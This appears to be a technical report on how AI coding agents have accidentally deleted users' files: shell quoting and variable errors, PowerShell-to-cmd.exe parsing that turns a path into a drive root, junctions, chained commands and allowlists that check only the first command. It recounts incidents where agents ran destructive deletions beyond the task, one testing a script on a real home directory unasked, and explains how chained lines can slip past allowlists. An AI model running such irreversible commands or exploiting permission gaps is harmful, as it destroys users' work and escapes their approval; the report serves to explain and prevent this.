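| `rm -rf /home/ana/work/shop backup` | `/home/ana/work/shop` and `backup` | the project |
| `rm -rf "/home/ana/work/shop backup"` | `/home/ana/work/shop backup` | the copy |
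| `rm -rf /home/ana/work/shop\ backup` | `/home/ana/work/shop backup` | the copy |

The first command deletes the project and keeps the copy. If the path were in a variable, `rm -rf $COPY` would do the same in Bash, but not in zsh with its default settings. When the space is typed directly in the command, every Unix shell splits the path there.

Wildcards are safer than unquoted variables when a path contains spaces. Bash expands filenames after word splitting, so a match such as `shop backup` stays in one piece, and `rm -rf /home/ana/work/*backup` deletes only `shop backup`. The same order creates a risk with unquoted variables, because Bash inserts the variable's value first and then expands any asterisk in it as a wildcard.

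### One variable for two purposes

In the errors so far, the shell expanded the model's text into an unintended path. A command can also delete the wrong folder when the shell expands a variable correctly, if the script has changed the variable's value and the model wrote the command for the old one.

On 26 August 2026, the developer Sebastien Guillemot posted a thread about losing the contents of his development machine. In *Bad news*, Guillemot (2026) says he wanted to clear agents' leftovers from /tmp and had asked Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, to give each agent a temporary part of the directory. To spare files still in use, Fable wrote a script to detect running agents. Guillemot replied that it felt over-complicated.

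Without being asked by Guillemot, Fable then started an adversarial review of its own design. The review set off a safety classifier twice, and each time the software switched models, first to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 noticed that a symbolic link inside /tmp could lead a delete to files elsewhere, and wrote a "safe" delete script meant to remove nothing outside /tmp. Opus 4.8 then tried to delete the home directory to prove that the script worked.

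Tom's Hardware describes the fatal step in more detail. The test checked whether the script would recognise /tmp and the home directory as dangerous targets, and it did. But the test also had a clean-up step, which used the same variable name as the test itself, and the clean-up deleted the home directory. Tom's Hardware puts the loss at 700 GB, including a week's work. The following lines, invented for ana, show how this can happen:

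```
target=/tmp/guard-test      # a scratch folder for the test
mkdir -p "$target"
target="$HOME"              # the path that the guard should refuse
safe_delete "$target"       # the guard refuses it
rm -rf "$target"            # clean-up, meant for the scratch folder
```

The last line expands to `rm -rf /home/ana`. The variable has a value and the quotes are in the right place, so the shell reports no error. The guard doesn't stop the command because the clean-up calls `rm` directly.

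The two accounts don't fully agree on what caused the damage. Guillemot wrote that the sandbox "didn't work" and joked that /tmp was the one thing the delete script could not delete, which suggests that the guarded script was responsible. Tom's Hardware says that the guard worked correctly and the clean-up caused the damage. Its version is more specific and explains how a working check could end in a deletion. In both versions, the model ran its test on a real home directory when a scratch folder would have been enough.

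Guillemot stopped the process too late to save much, but he later recovered a good deal. Many files were on GitHub, and he used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to piece together fragments of others from Git data, temporary folders and session logs. The session logs were among the few things left on the machine, so this case is better documented than most.

Tom's Hardware suggests in its headline that the automatic switch to Opus 4.8 may have contributed. According to Guillemot, the switches came first, and Opus 4.8 then wrote the delete script and ran the test. His account does not show that Fable would have done better. Tom's Hardware argues that Fable 5 outperforms Opus 4.8 on coding tasks and so might have noticed the clash between the variables. This is a reasonable guess, but general coding scores are weak evidence about one particular slip, and nobody has reported giving both models the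 same task repeatedly. Opus 4.8 was also the model that spotted the danger of symbolic links. If the post about the August 2026 backup loss is accurate, that loss happened with Opus 5, so using a newer model does not guarantee that files are safe.

A loss in July 2026 may have had a related cause. AkitaOnRails reports a post by Matt Shumer, who was using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A subagent (a second agent that the first one starts for part of a task) was reviewing work when it reportedly expanded the `HOME` variable incorrectly and ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`. Shumer stopped the command after it had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. But `HOME` normally holds the path of the user's home directory, and `/Users/mattsdevbox` looks like Shumer's. If it is, the expansion was correct, and the model had probably expected `HOME` to hold something else, such as the path of a temporary folder.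 The description is too brief to confirm this.

### Defensive forms

Shell programmers can use several safeguards to stop a delete command when there is a mistake. After the Steam bug, SlashGear's *Steam On Linux Bug Can Delete All User's Files* reported that people were proposing the simplest one, checking that `STEAMROOT` is not empty before deleting.

After `set -u`, a Bash script stops with an error if it uses a variable that has never been given a value, but not if the variable has been set to empty text. Suppose the agent writes `OUT=$(cd dist && pwd)` to store the full path of the folder `dist`. If `dist` does not exist, `cd` fails, `pwd` never runs, and `OUT` is set to empty text, which `set -u` allows. Writing the path as `"${OUT:?}"/*` stops the command if `OUT` is either unset or empty.

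Quotation marks address a different group of errors. If the model in the December case had quoted all four targets, the last would have been `"~/"`, a folder named `~` that probably didn't exist in the repository, and `rm` would have skipped it.

| Error | Quotes around each path | `set -u` | `${OUT:?}` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stray tilde as an extra target | stops it | no effect | no effect |
| Folder named `~` | stops it | no effect | no effect |
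| Variable never set | no effect | stops it | stops it |
| Variable set but empty | no effect | no effect | stops it |
| Path with a space | stops it | no effect | no effect |
| Variable reused with another value | no effect | no effect | no effect |

(The wildcard in `"$OUT"/*` has to stay outside the quotes, or it stops being a wildcard.)

When a variable has been reused, only checking its value helps. Putting `printf '%s\n'` in front of the whole command, as in `printf '%s\n' rm -rf "$target"`, makes the shell expand the line and print the resulting words, one per line, without deleting anything. In ana's test script, the output would have included /home/ana. This gives the model the expanded path, which it otherwise doesn't get because a successful `rm` prints nothing about the paths it received.

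All of these forms work only if whoever writes the command includes them. An agent can generally follow an instruction to use them and still omit them from the one line that needs them.

### What is particular to agents

The shell applies the same rules to a model's command as to a person's, and the Steam script shows that people make such errors too. AkitaOnRails calls an agent's misplaced `rm -rf` "a new category of human error, outsourced". He first suspects a vague prompt, such as a request to clean up that doesn't define what counts as rubbish.

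Unclear instructions explain some deletions better than these. A vague request can lead an agent to choose the wrong folders, but a request to tidy an old repository can't be read as a request to delete `~/`. In issue 12637, the agent had apparently chosen the right folder. Guillemot had named the folder he wanted cleaned, and the model tried on its own to delete his home directory. Clearer instructions might have changed what happened in any of these sessions, but they would not have corrected the errors with the tilde or the variable.

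Agents differ from people in how these errors arise. A person who sees a folder called `~` is likely to stop and think, partly because they use that symbol for their home directory every day. An agent can create the folder, come across it later and write the command to remove it in one session, without anyone looking at the disk in between. It may also switch between shell commands, Python and configuration files, and the tilde has a different meaning in each.

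The Steam bug was in a script that many people ran. It caused damage only under unusual conditions, such as when a user had moved a folder, and once users found the faulty line, Valve could correct it for everyone. An agent usually writes a new command and runs it once, on the user's own files, so the first test is often the real deletion. If the command goes wrong, there may be no script to correct, and the agent can make the same mistake in a slightly different command in the next session.

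## Quoting errors and junctions on Windows

On Windows, an agent's delete command often passes through PowerShell and then cmd.exe, rather than the single shell usual on Linux and macOS. PowerShell and cmd.exe treat quotation marks differently, and users of Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Antigravity have reported losing most of a drive as a result. Where the command was logged, the model had written the correct path in full.

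### Why two shells read one command

Coding agents on Windows commonly run commands in PowerShell. Claude Code does so when Bash is absent, according to Anthropic. PowerShell runs `Remove-Item` itself, but `rmdir /s /q` is built into cmd.exe. In PowerShell, `rmdir` and `rm` are aliases for `Remove-Item`, so to run the cmd.exe version the agent has to put `cmd /c` in front of it, which starts cmd.exe for that one line. PowerShell interprets the line first, and cmd.exe then interprets what PowerShell passes to it.

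In several reports, the agent switched to cmd.exe because `Remove-Item` had failed or seemed to have failed. A common cause of failure is that a running program has a file open. Switching shells doesn't solve that problem, because Windows protects the open file from deletion in either shell.

Another reason is a path with square brackets, which PowerShell treats as a wildcard. Next.js, a framework for building websites, uses folder names such as `[episodeId]`. PowerShell reads this as any one of the characters between the brackets, so it doesn't find the folder. *Possible catastrophic deletion triggered by Remove-Item path expansion in Cursor*, posted by a user running a version from October 2025, lists four commands that the agent ran on such a folder. The agent tried `Remove-Item` with the plain path, then tried to list the folder with the brackets escaped, then tried `Remove-Item` again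 with escaped brackets. Finally, it switched to `cmd /c "rmdir /s /q ..."`, and the user found the whole F: drive wiped.

The way the fourth command quotes the path explains the loss of the rest of the drive outside `f:\work\my-project`. The thread's title names `Remove-Item` as the cause, but the wildcards passed to it could only match folders below that directory.

### How the target becomes the drive root

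To include a quotation mark in a double-quoted PowerShell string, the writer can double it or put a backtick before it, according to Microsoft's *about_Quoting_Rules*. Bash, JSON and Python use a backslash instead. Even on Windows, programs that use Microsoft's C startup code read `\"` as a literal quotation mark, according to *Parsing C Command-Line Arguments*. A model's training data therefore contains many correct uses of `\"`. But *about_Parsing* notes that PowerShell does not recognise the backslash as an escape character.

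Suppose ana now works on a Windows computer, with her project in `C:\Users\ana\work\shop`. The agent wants to delete the build folder and gives PowerShell this line:

```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"C:\Users\ana\work\shop\build\""
```

In Windows PowerShell 5.1, the version supplied with Windows, the line changes as follows:

1. PowerShell opens a string at the first quotation mark and closes it at the second, even though a backslash precedes it. The string is `rmdir /s /q \`, with the backslash as its last character.
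2. The text after the closing mark becomes a separate argument, `C:\Users\ana\work\shop\build\`. The two quotation marks at the end enclose nothing and disappear.
3. PowerShell joins the arguments with spaces. It puts new quotation marks around the first string because that string contains spaces, so cmd.exe receives `/c "rmdir /s /q \" C:\Users\ana\work\shop\build\`.
4. cmd.exe keeps the quotation marks after `/c` only under certain conditions, which Microsoft's *cmd* lists. One is that the quoted text is the name of an executable file. `rmdir /s /q \` is not, so cmd.exe removes the marks.
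5. The command is now `rmdir /s /q \ C:\Users\ana\work\shop\build\`, which has two targets. The first is a bare backslash, the root of the current drive.

`rmdir` then deletes everything on the drive that ana's account has permission to delete. The build folder is still in the command as the second target.

The accident follows from how the two shells handle the line, though none of these Microsoft pages describes it. The cmd.exe step alone would not cause it. If ana typed the same command in a cmd.exe window, the backslash and the path would stay together, and `rmdir` would receive a malformed path instead of a separate backslash.

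PowerShell 7.3 changed how it passes quotation marks to other programs, but by default it still uses the older method for cmd.exe. The GitHub issue *Experimental feature PSNativeCommandArgumentPassing breaks cmd /c calls with embedded double quotes* had reported a problem with an experimental version of the change. PowerShell 7 may also double a backslash at the end of a quoted argument, so its result can differ from the example.

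Microsoft has documented the wider problem for its Azure command-line tool, which also runs through cmd.exe on Windows. *quoting-issues-with-powershell.md* tells users to allow for two rounds of parsing, since a symbol reaches the tool only if both leave it intact.

Either of these lines would delete only the build folder:

```
cmd /c 'rmdir /s /q "C:\Users\ana\work\shop\build"'
Remove-Item -LiteralPath 'C:\Users\ana\work\shop\build' -Recurse -Force
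```

In the first command, the single quotes make PowerShell pass the inner double quotes through intact, and cmd.exe removes only the outer pair that PowerShell adds. The second command avoids cmd.exe, and `-LiteralPath` also stops PowerShell from treating square brackets as wildcards.

### Drive wipes that match this pattern

The most detailed evidence is the loss of a C: drive on 15 June 2026. The user had asked Cursor to move a workspace folder from the Desktop to the D: drive. After moving it, the agent decided to remove the empty folder left behind. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, the user quotes the command from Cursor's stored conversation, and it has exactly the same form as ana's example. The user lost about 200 GB and had to reinstall Windows.

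The recorded output suggests that the command's target was a bare backslash, and not that the command had turned into `rmdir /s /q C:\`, as the user concluded. The output contains about 95 kilobytes of "Access denied" lines, and the quoted ones begin with `\PROGRA~1\`, the short name of the Program Files folder, without a drive letter. If the target had been `C:\`, the lines would normally begin with `C:\`. A bare backslash refers to whichever drive the shell is working on, so the same mistake can wipe D: or F:.

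The same form of command deleted files on a D: drive on 28 July, when an agent in Cursor tried to delete one temporary folder after converting some spreadsheets. In *[Windows] Agent Shell*, the user reports that the file system's change journal recorded about 210,000 deletions in 40 seconds. The error output again listed paths from the root without a drive letter, including `\Program Files\cursor`. The agent saw an error code and found that the temporary folder still existed, so it treated the clean-up as an ordinary failure.

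This user blamed a backslash at the end of the folder's path and the fact that the shell was working inside the folder it was deleting. But the path did not end in a backslash; the one in the logged command was part of the `\"` that the model had used to escape the closing quotation mark. The working directory explains why the temporary folder survived, since `rmdir` cannot remove the folder it is running in, but the C: drive command shows the same damage with a different target. Moving to a parent folder first, as the user recommends, would still leave the bare backslash in the command. Cursor's staff agreed that the quoting could make the delete resolve to the drive root and said they were tracking the pattern.

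Neither logged path contained a space, though people often mention paths with spaces when explaining these losses. A space can split a badly quoted path into additional targets.

Other reports describe similar losses in less detail:

- In February 2026, a Reddit user asked Codex for a script to remove Python's cache folders and lost the contents of an F: drive. Herter (2026), in *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error*, attributes this to a backslash where PowerShell required a backtick, and Gizmochina's *single character in ai generated script wipes developers hard drive* (2026) also describes a path reduced to a single backslash.
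- On 13 May 2026, a Cursor agent running as administrator on a Windows server answered the prompt "sync" with a command that removed about 250 GB from C:, according to *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command*.
- In *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, a user lost games and other files on D: when the agent tried to delete one add-on folder for ComfyUI, an image-generation program.
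- The user who posted *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C* had asked for a copy of a Git repository, but the agent decided that an old build folder might need clearing first.
- On 21 July 2026, Antigravity wiped much of a C: drive after a request to delete the session's working folders, and the agent's later explanation, quoted in *CRITICAL BUG*, gives the command as `rmdir /s /q \`.
- In *Agent wiped D*, a user running Cursor 3.17.21 lost about 80 GB after the agent failed to delete a program that was still open and switched to `rmdir`.

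In that last thread, a forum member and then staff suggested opening Cursor on a narrower folder. This would not have prevented the error, because the workspace was already `d:\cursor\cursorgzq` and a bare backslash refers to the drive root from any folder on the drive. Elsewhere, staff acknowledged that Cursor had no terminal sandbox on Windows to stop such a command.

The cause is less clear in a Codex case described in *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*. The agent ran the same form of command on a test folder called `qa,comma`. The command timed out after about 14 seconds and left the workspace folder in place but nearly empty. The user suspects that the path was lost and `rmdir` acted on the current folder. A bare backslash could have produced the same result if the process had permission to delete only inside the workspace, or if the timeout stopped it early. The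 user does not say whether anything else on the drive was missing.

### The request to remove tools/conedison

In 2026, a Cursor user working on a Next.js project wanted the agent to remove only the subfolder `tools/conedison`, but lost most of a Windows user profile.

In *Agent ran rmdir /s /q on Windows and deleted user profile data*, the user says that the agent tries `Remove-Item` first and, "if that fails (file in use)", switches to `rmdir`, which was run with a quoted path containing spaces. The user blamed bad quoting or a wrong target. The Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders disappeared, along with most of the project, leaving only fragments that included AppData, where programs keep their settings, and Cursor's own `.cursor` folder.

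The user labelled these steps "approximate" and did not post the exact command. The remark about a file in use seems to describe what the agent does in general, so it is unclear whether a locked file caused this failure. It is also unclear which path `rmdir` received.

The damage is consistent with a delete command that received a bare backslash as its path and started at the root of the C: drive. Account permissions would have confined most of the damage to the user's profile, so the concentration of losses there doesn't show that the profile was the target. Files that running programs had open would have survived, which could explain why parts of AppData and `.cursor` remained. The command might instead have named the profile directly, for instance if the path was split at a space. Neither explanation can be confirmed without the log.

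Cursor's staff did not give a cause in this thread. They said they were working on models that do not escalate to `/s /q` unless clearly needed, and on guardrails for commands that run automatically. The user accepted some of the blame but argued that Cursor should not allow such commands by default. After trying two competing tools, the user went back to Cursor and now runs it in a separate environment.

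### Junctions and symbolic links

A correctly quoted command can also delete files outside the project directory if a folder inside the project is a pointer to another location. Windows has two common kinds of pointer, junctions and symbolic links. A junction points to another folder on the same computer, using that folder's full path. A symbolic link can point to a file or a folder, use a relative path, and lead to another computer on the network. Creating a symbolic link normally requires administrator rights or Windows' Developer Mode, whereas an ordinary user can create a junction. Development tools therefore often use junctions to make one copy of files appear in several places.

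Suppose Ana creates a test copy of her project in `C:\Users\ana\test`. To save space, she makes `test\photos` a junction to `C:\Users\ana\photos`. The junction contains no pictures of its own. If a program deletes `test\photos\june.jpg`, Windows follows the junction and deletes the original.

To remove the test copy safely, a program has to delete the junction without deleting anything beyond it. Most standard tools do this when they find a link inside the folder they are removing:

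| Command or function | What it does with a link inside the folder |
|---|---|
| `rm -r` on Linux and macOS | Removes the symbolic link only |
| `rmdir /s` in current versions of Windows | Removes the junction or symbolic link only |
| `Remove-Item -Recurse` in PowerShell 7 | Removes the junction or symbolic link only |
| Python's `shutil.rmtree`, version 3.8 or later | Removes the junction or symbolic link only |
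| Python's `shutil.rmtree` before version 3.8 | Removes a symbolic link only, but empties the folder behind a junction |

If the path given to `shutil.rmtree` is itself a symbolic link, the function raises an error and deletes nothing. Python's `os.unlink` removes a symbolic link without touching its target, and `os.rmdir` can do the same for a junction.

These protections apply only when the tool itself encounters the link. With `rm -rf link/*`, the shell follows the link and passes `rm` the paths of the files in the target directory. Each path names an ordinary file, so `rm` deletes it. On Windows, `rmdir /s /q test\photos\2019` likewise deletes the real folder `photos\2019`.

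A Python script that finds and deletes files one at a time has to check for links and junctions itself. `os.path.islink` returns true for a symbolic link but false for a junction, so Python 3.12 added `os.path.isjunction`. A script that uses both can still go wrong, because only the junction itself is marked as one, and both functions return false for the ordinary folders below it.

### 48,218 files behind 614 junctions

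In September 2026, a Reddit user reported that Claude Code had deleted tens of thousands of files through junctions. The user had software for analysing historical stock-options data and gave the agent 11 repair jobs. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the agent was told to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the jobs went smoothly.

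The eleventh task was to rebuild a test environment that the user called a mirror. It contained 614 junctions pointing back to the live working files. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, the agent found that the existing script, `build_mirror.py`, could not refresh the mirror in place. It then wrote its own clean-up script, and the deletion came from that script rather than from `rm -rf` or `rmdir`.

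The script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds. It was meant to delete 7,332 of them, which belonged to the old mirror, but the other 48,218 came from the live project. The agent noticed the damage and told the user, "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something."

TechRadar's two articles explain the failure differently:

| | *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* | *'I broke something'* |
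|---|---|---|
| Did the script recognise junctions? | Yes, it had safeguards for linked folders | No, it did not recognise them as pointers |
| What went wrong? | It protected only the folders at junction level, not those nested below | It followed the junctions and deleted the files behind them |

The first version describes a script that checks each folder for the junction mark, leaves the 614 that have it in place, and then treats everything below them as ordinary folders. The second describes a script with no working check, but it may be a shorter account of the same error, since a script that checks only the top folder still follows the junction.

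The damage to Git fits the first version better. Git's `objects` folder holds the stored contents of the files, `refs` records which version each branch points to, and `logs` records how those pointers have changed. All three were lost, but the index, Git's list of the files it tracks, survived. The index is a single file directly inside `.git`, while the other three are folders one level down. If a junction led to `.git`, a script that kept the folder at the junction but deleted the folders inside it would leave this pattern. This is an inference, and neither article includes the script. Both articles rely on a Reddit post that its author has since deleted.

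The Git index was intact and still listed thousands of file names, but Git had no file contents to restore. The user admitted to not using GitHub properly, and commenters focused on the missing remote copy. A backup would have limited the loss, but the user had already told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The copy contained junctions that led to some of the original folders.

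The script could have avoided the deletion by not listing the contents of junctions. Resolving each path before deleting it would also have shown that some targets were outside the mirror.

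## Delete commands inside a chain of commands

Agents often put several commands on one line, for example to change folder, delete old output and start a new build. A recursive delete in such a line can remove different files depending on whether the commands before it worked. Even a delete with correct quotes and a sensible wildcard can run in the wrong folder if the command to change folder fails.

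### What the operators do

When a command finishes, it returns an exit code, which is 0 for success and any other number for failure. Bash has several ways of joining two commands, and GNU's *Lists of Commands* defines the most important ones by that code:

- `a && b` runs `b` only if `a` succeeds.
- `a || b` runs `b` only if `a` fails.
- `a ; b` runs `b` after `a`, whether or not `a` succeeded. A new line does the same.
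- `a & b` starts `a` in the background and runs `b` without waiting.
- `a | b`, a pipe, starts both and feeds the output of `a` to `b`.

Suppose ana has opened the agent on `/home/ana/work`, which contains `shop` and `thesis`, and the shell is in `work`. The agent is trying to empty `shop/dist`, where the finished website goes. It writes `cd shop/dist` to change folder, then `rm -rf ./*`, which deletes everything in the working directory except hidden files. But the last build failed, so `shop/dist` doesn't exist and `cd` fails.

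| How the agent joins the two commands | What `rm` deletes if `shop/dist` is missing | What `rm` deletes if `shop/dist` exists |
|---|---|---|
| Only on success (`&&`) | nothing | the contents of `shop/dist` |
| Only on failure | `shop` and `thesis` | nothing |
| Regardless (`;`) | `shop` and `thesis` | the contents of `shop/dist` |
| New line | `shop` and `thesis` | the contents of `shop/dist` |
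| Background (`&`) | `shop` and `thesis` | `shop` and `thesis` |
| Pipe | `shop` and `thesis` | `shop` and `thesis` |

In the last two rows, Bash runs `cd` in a separate copy of the shell, so `rm` still runs in the original folder. An agent has little reason to write either command in Bash, but `&` in cmd.exe means what `;` means in Bash, and a model that confuses the two shells could use `&` by mistake.

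When `;` joins the commands, the agent may not notice the damage. The failed `cd` prints an error message, but the line returns the exit code of its last command, `rm`, which succeeded.

The safest operator is `&&`, though it only tests what comes immediately before it. In `cd shop/dist && npm run clean ; rm -rf ./*`, the delete follows a semicolon and runs anyway. Mixing operators can also mislead. An agent might write this line to create the folder if it is missing:

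`cd shop/dist || mkdir shop/dist && rm -rf ./*`

Bash gives `&&` and `||` equal precedence and evaluates them from left to right. When `cd` fails, `mkdir` creates the folder and succeeds, so `rm` runs next. It runs in `/home/ana/work` because the shell is still in that directory, not in the new folder.

A `cd` can also succeed but go to the wrong directory. If `OUT` has no value, `cd $OUT && rm -rf ./*` becomes `cd && rm -rf ./*`. Without a path, `cd` goes to the home directory and returns 0, so `rm` starts deleting there. With a full path, as in `rm -rf /home/ana/work/shop/dist`, the delete doesn't depend on `cd`.

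Windows PowerShell 5.1 doesn't support `&&` or `||`, which were added in PowerShell 7. An agent that gets an error for `&&` may replace it with `;`, which PowerShell accepts. However, commands after a semicolon run even if `cd` fails, so a delete command can then remove files from the directory the agent meant to leave.

### When a change of folder carries over

A model that has run `cd shop/dist` in one command may leave `cd` out of the next, as if the shell were still in that directory. Only some products keep the shell in the same directory between commands.

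Claude Code runs each Bash command in a separate process, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*. After a `cd` in the main session, later Bash commands start in the new folder if it is inside the project directory or another folder the user has added. Otherwise, Claude Code returns to the project directory and adds "Shell cwd was reset to" and that directory's name to the result the model reads. Subagents never keep a change of folder. A `cd` also has no lasting effect if its command runs past the time limit and Claude Code moves it to the background. Users can set `CLAUDE_BASH_MAINTAIN_PROJECT_WORKING_DIR=1` to start every command in the project directory. Variables set with `export` do not carry over in any of these cases.

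When developers build their own agents with Anthropic's *Bash tool*, however, their application keeps one shell running, so both the folder and the variables persist. v0, an agent for building web applications, starts a fresh shell in the project root for every command, so it chains commands deliberately, as v0's *Terminal commands* explains. Cursor's command-line version can run shell commands from within a conversation, and Tech Dev Notes' *Shell Mode* (2026), a copy of Cursor's documentation, recommends lines such as `cd subdir && npm test`.

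Suppose ana's agent sends two separate commands, `cd shop/build` and then `rm -rf ./*`. In Claude Code's main session, the second command empties the build folder. If a subagent that started in `/home/ana/work` sends the same two commands, neither fails, but the second runs in `/home/ana/work` and deletes both `shop` and `thesis`.

This mistake can delete files outside the opened folder if the path contains `..`. If ana had opened the agent on `shop`, a subagent trying to empty `build` might run `cd build/cache` and then `rm -rf ../*`. The second command would start in `shop`, where `..` is `/home/ana/work`, so it would again delete the thesis.

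A model can also make the opposite mistake and run a command as if the shell had returned to the project directory. nikiforovall.blog's *If you find Claude Code struggle with working dir* says Claude gets confused because `cd` lasts for the rest of the session. *Stateless Tools*, an engineer's advice on designing tools for models, describes Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from early 2025, as very bad at keeping track of the working directory, and recommends arranging projects so that every command can run from one folder. These are two people's impressions of older versions, and neither measured how often the confusion occurred. The mistake is sometimes harmless. If the shell is in `thesis` and the model runs `rm -rf shop/build`, the path doesn't exist there, so `rm -f` deletes nothing and returns 0.

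### When the tool uses the wrong folder

Cursor can run a command in a different folder from the one the model requested. The model names the folder in the `working_directory` field of Cursor's tool for running commands. In April 2026, a user reported in *`Shell` tool does not reliably honor `working_directory`* that `pwd`, which prints the working directory, returned the project root when the model had asked for a subfolder. Cursor's staff checked the logs for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and found that both models had sent the correct folder, but Cursor had run the command in the workspace root. Afterwards, Cursor's record of the session showed the subfolder as the working directory.

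The fault remained in a test build that staff had hoped would fix it. A Linux user running a version built in late August 2026 described the same behaviour in *Shell `working_directory` parameter doesn't affect things inside the sandbox*. *Shell working_directory ignored in multi-repo workspaces* reports that commands could keep running in the first repository in a workspace even when the model gave the full path of another.

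These users complained of confused agents and failing Git commands, but none described a deletion. If the model had issued `rm -rf ./*` for a build folder, the same fault would have emptied the workspace root or the wrong repository. Chaining `cd` and the delete command with `&&` avoids relying on the `working_directory` field.

Cursor also has trouble when an agent deletes the folder its shell is using. In *Agent gets confused when shell tool points at directory it removes*, Keith described an agent that deleted a temporary copy of a repository and then treated the shell as unresponsive. Staff confirmed that the next command then fails silently or hangs, when it should report to the model that the folder no longer exists.

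### The command of 13 August 2025

The Mac user fegome90-cmd, who lost documents and configuration files, posted the full line that Cursor had run at about 14:30 on 13 August 2025:

`rm -rf ~ && ls -la`

The user had asked for help with a problem in a web demo that was part of a local JavaScript project. The first command deletes the home directory, because the shell expands the tilde to that directory's path. The second, `ls -la`, only lists the contents of the working directory, including hidden files.

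Here `&&` gave no protection because the delete came first. It only made the listing depend on the delete succeeding. The listing probably didn't run, because the user wrote that macOS had blocked some of the deletions, and `rm` returns a failure code when it can't remove something it finds.

The agent may have meant to delete a stray folder named `~`, as in Claude Code issue 12637, and then use the listing to check that the folder was gone. This is a guess, because fegome90-cmd mentions no such folder and Cursor's staff did not explain the command.

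Staff recommended using Auto-run, which runs commands without asking, only in an isolated environment. They also suggested turning it off or setting an allowlist. An allowlist without `rm` would have stopped this line however Cursor checked it, because `rm` is the first word. If the agent had written `ls -la && rm -rf ~`, the result would have depended on whether Cursor checked the commands after `ls`.

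### A copy command that ends in rmdir

In the 2026 thread *Critical incident*, a Windows user reported that a Cursor agent had left the open repository and deleted a Documents folder containing source code. The user said the agent had also changed Windows paths, deleted stored credentials and damaged installed programs. The user kept the logs but didn't post them because they might contain sensitive information.

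A later post gave two examples of commands that a user might accept because they look harmless. The first copies five folders and deletes nothing. The second uses cmd.exe to copy the contents of a folder and then remove the folder. With shorter paths and fewer options, it amounts to this:

```
xcopy /e legal\legal\* legal\ >nul & rmdir /s /q legal\legal
```

The line moves files up one level, from `legal\legal` to `legal`. `xcopy` copies the files, and `rmdir` removes the originals. cmd.exe runs the command after `&` whether or not the first one worked, so `rmdir` would delete the originals even if the copy failed. With `&&` instead of `&`, `rmdir` would run only after a successful copy. The `>nul` hides `xcopy`'s normal output, including the number of files copied.

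Cursor's staff agreed that a chain can look like a harmless `xcopy` and still end with `rmdir /s /q`. One mistake in quoting or path expansion could then make the command delete a different location. They added that cmd.exe and PowerShell inconsistently handle the symbols in `[locale]` and `(auth)`, two folder names in the posted commands. Of the two shells, only PowerShell treats square brackets as a wildcard. Outside quotation marks, PowerShell evaluates the contents of parentheses first, whereas cmd.exe can use parentheses to group commands.

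Nothing in the thread shows that this line caused the loss of the Documents folder. The user posted it as an example. If run as posted from the project directory, it should delete only `legal\legal`, which is inside the project. It doesn't contain the escaped quotation marks that reduced the path to a bare backslash in the drive wipes. If a different command deleted Documents, it would be in the logs that the user withheld.

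### How an allowlist judges a chain

Allowlists usually contain commands or the beginnings of commands, such as `cd` or `git status`. A program can apply them to a chain in three ways. For `cd shop/dist ; rm -rf ./*`, the results are:

| What the program compares with the list | If the list contains only `cd` | If the list contains `cd` and `rm` |
|---|---|---|
| The first word | runs unasked | runs unasked |
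| Each part separately | asks | runs unasked |
| The whole line | asks | asks |

A program that compares the whole command line with its list of allowed commands would run the line without asking the user only if the list contained that exact line or a pattern that matched all of it.

According to a pre-release copy of its documentation, Amazon's coding agent Kiro checks only the start of a command line against the user's trusted commands. If the user has trusted commands that start with `npm`, Kiro runs `npm install && docker build .` without asking, although it needs approval to run `docker build .` alone. This is risky because agents often begin a line with `cd`, which looks safe to trust, and a user who trusts it could also be allowing a delete command later in the line.

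Cursor users have reported the same problem. In *Serious permissions model for auto-run commands*, a user who manages cloud servers with OpenTofu noticed that the agent habitually ran `cd tofu && tofu apply -auto-approve`, and feared that allowing `cd` would let it change the servers without a prompt. In *Cursor not honoring command allowlist*, aldentharwood, who was running a version from November 2025, reported that with `cd` on the list, any command after `&&` could run without a prompt. After removing `cd`, the user had to approve nearly every command. Staff later said that Cursor had fixed this some time before, and that they couldn't reproduce it.

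In *Cursor arbitrarily blocking commands and not allowing them to be added*, another user, jrista, had the opposite complaint, that Cursor was asking about harmless command lines. In December 2025, staff told jrista that "the allowlist checks each command separately". They first suspected `cd` or `head`, which were already on the list, and then found that `pnpm list` seemed to be missing.

Cursor's current documentation is less clear than that statement. Cursor's *permissions.json reference* defines an entry as a command or the beginning of one, so `git` covers `git status` but not the separate program `gitk`. Cursor describes allowlists as a best-effort convenience and "not a security boundary". Neither this page nor Cursor's *Run Modes* explains how the entries apply to a chain. The command-line version has its own permission system, which, according to Cursor's *Permissions*, matches a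 shell rule against the "first token in the command line". Taken literally, this means that only the `cd` in ana's line would be checked, but the page gives no example with a chain. A user could test this by putting only `cd` on the allowlist and having the agent run a harmless line such as `cd shop && touch test.txt`.

According to its documentation, Claude Code runs a chain of commands without a prompt only if every part is allowed. The separators it recognises include all those in ana's example. A part is allowed if it matches an allow rule or is a read-only command, such as `ls` or a `cd` within the project directory. Rules that block a command or require a prompt apply if any part matches, so a rule that requires a prompt before `git clean` also requires one before `cd /tmp && git clean -f`. Claude Code splits PowerShell chains in the same way.

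If the user approves a chain of commands with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five. In Anthropic's example, approving `git status && npm test` saves a rule for `npm test`, which then applies whatever command comes before it. A user who saves approval for a chain that builds a project and then cleans up could therefore be allowing the clean-up command to run later, after a `cd` into a different directory.

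*Stop asking me* (2026) concludes that Claude Code checks the whole line rather than each command in it. A chain of `cd`, two `git` commands and `head` kept producing prompts even though the developer had allowed all four. A simpler explanation may be that Claude Code asks when a line changes to a different folder and then runs `git`, even if each part is read-only, because running `git` in a new folder can start scripts stored there. After a week of trying different rules, the developer allowed all Bash commands and listed a few dangerous ones to block. With those settings, a delete command runs without a prompt unless the list covers it or another check intervenes.

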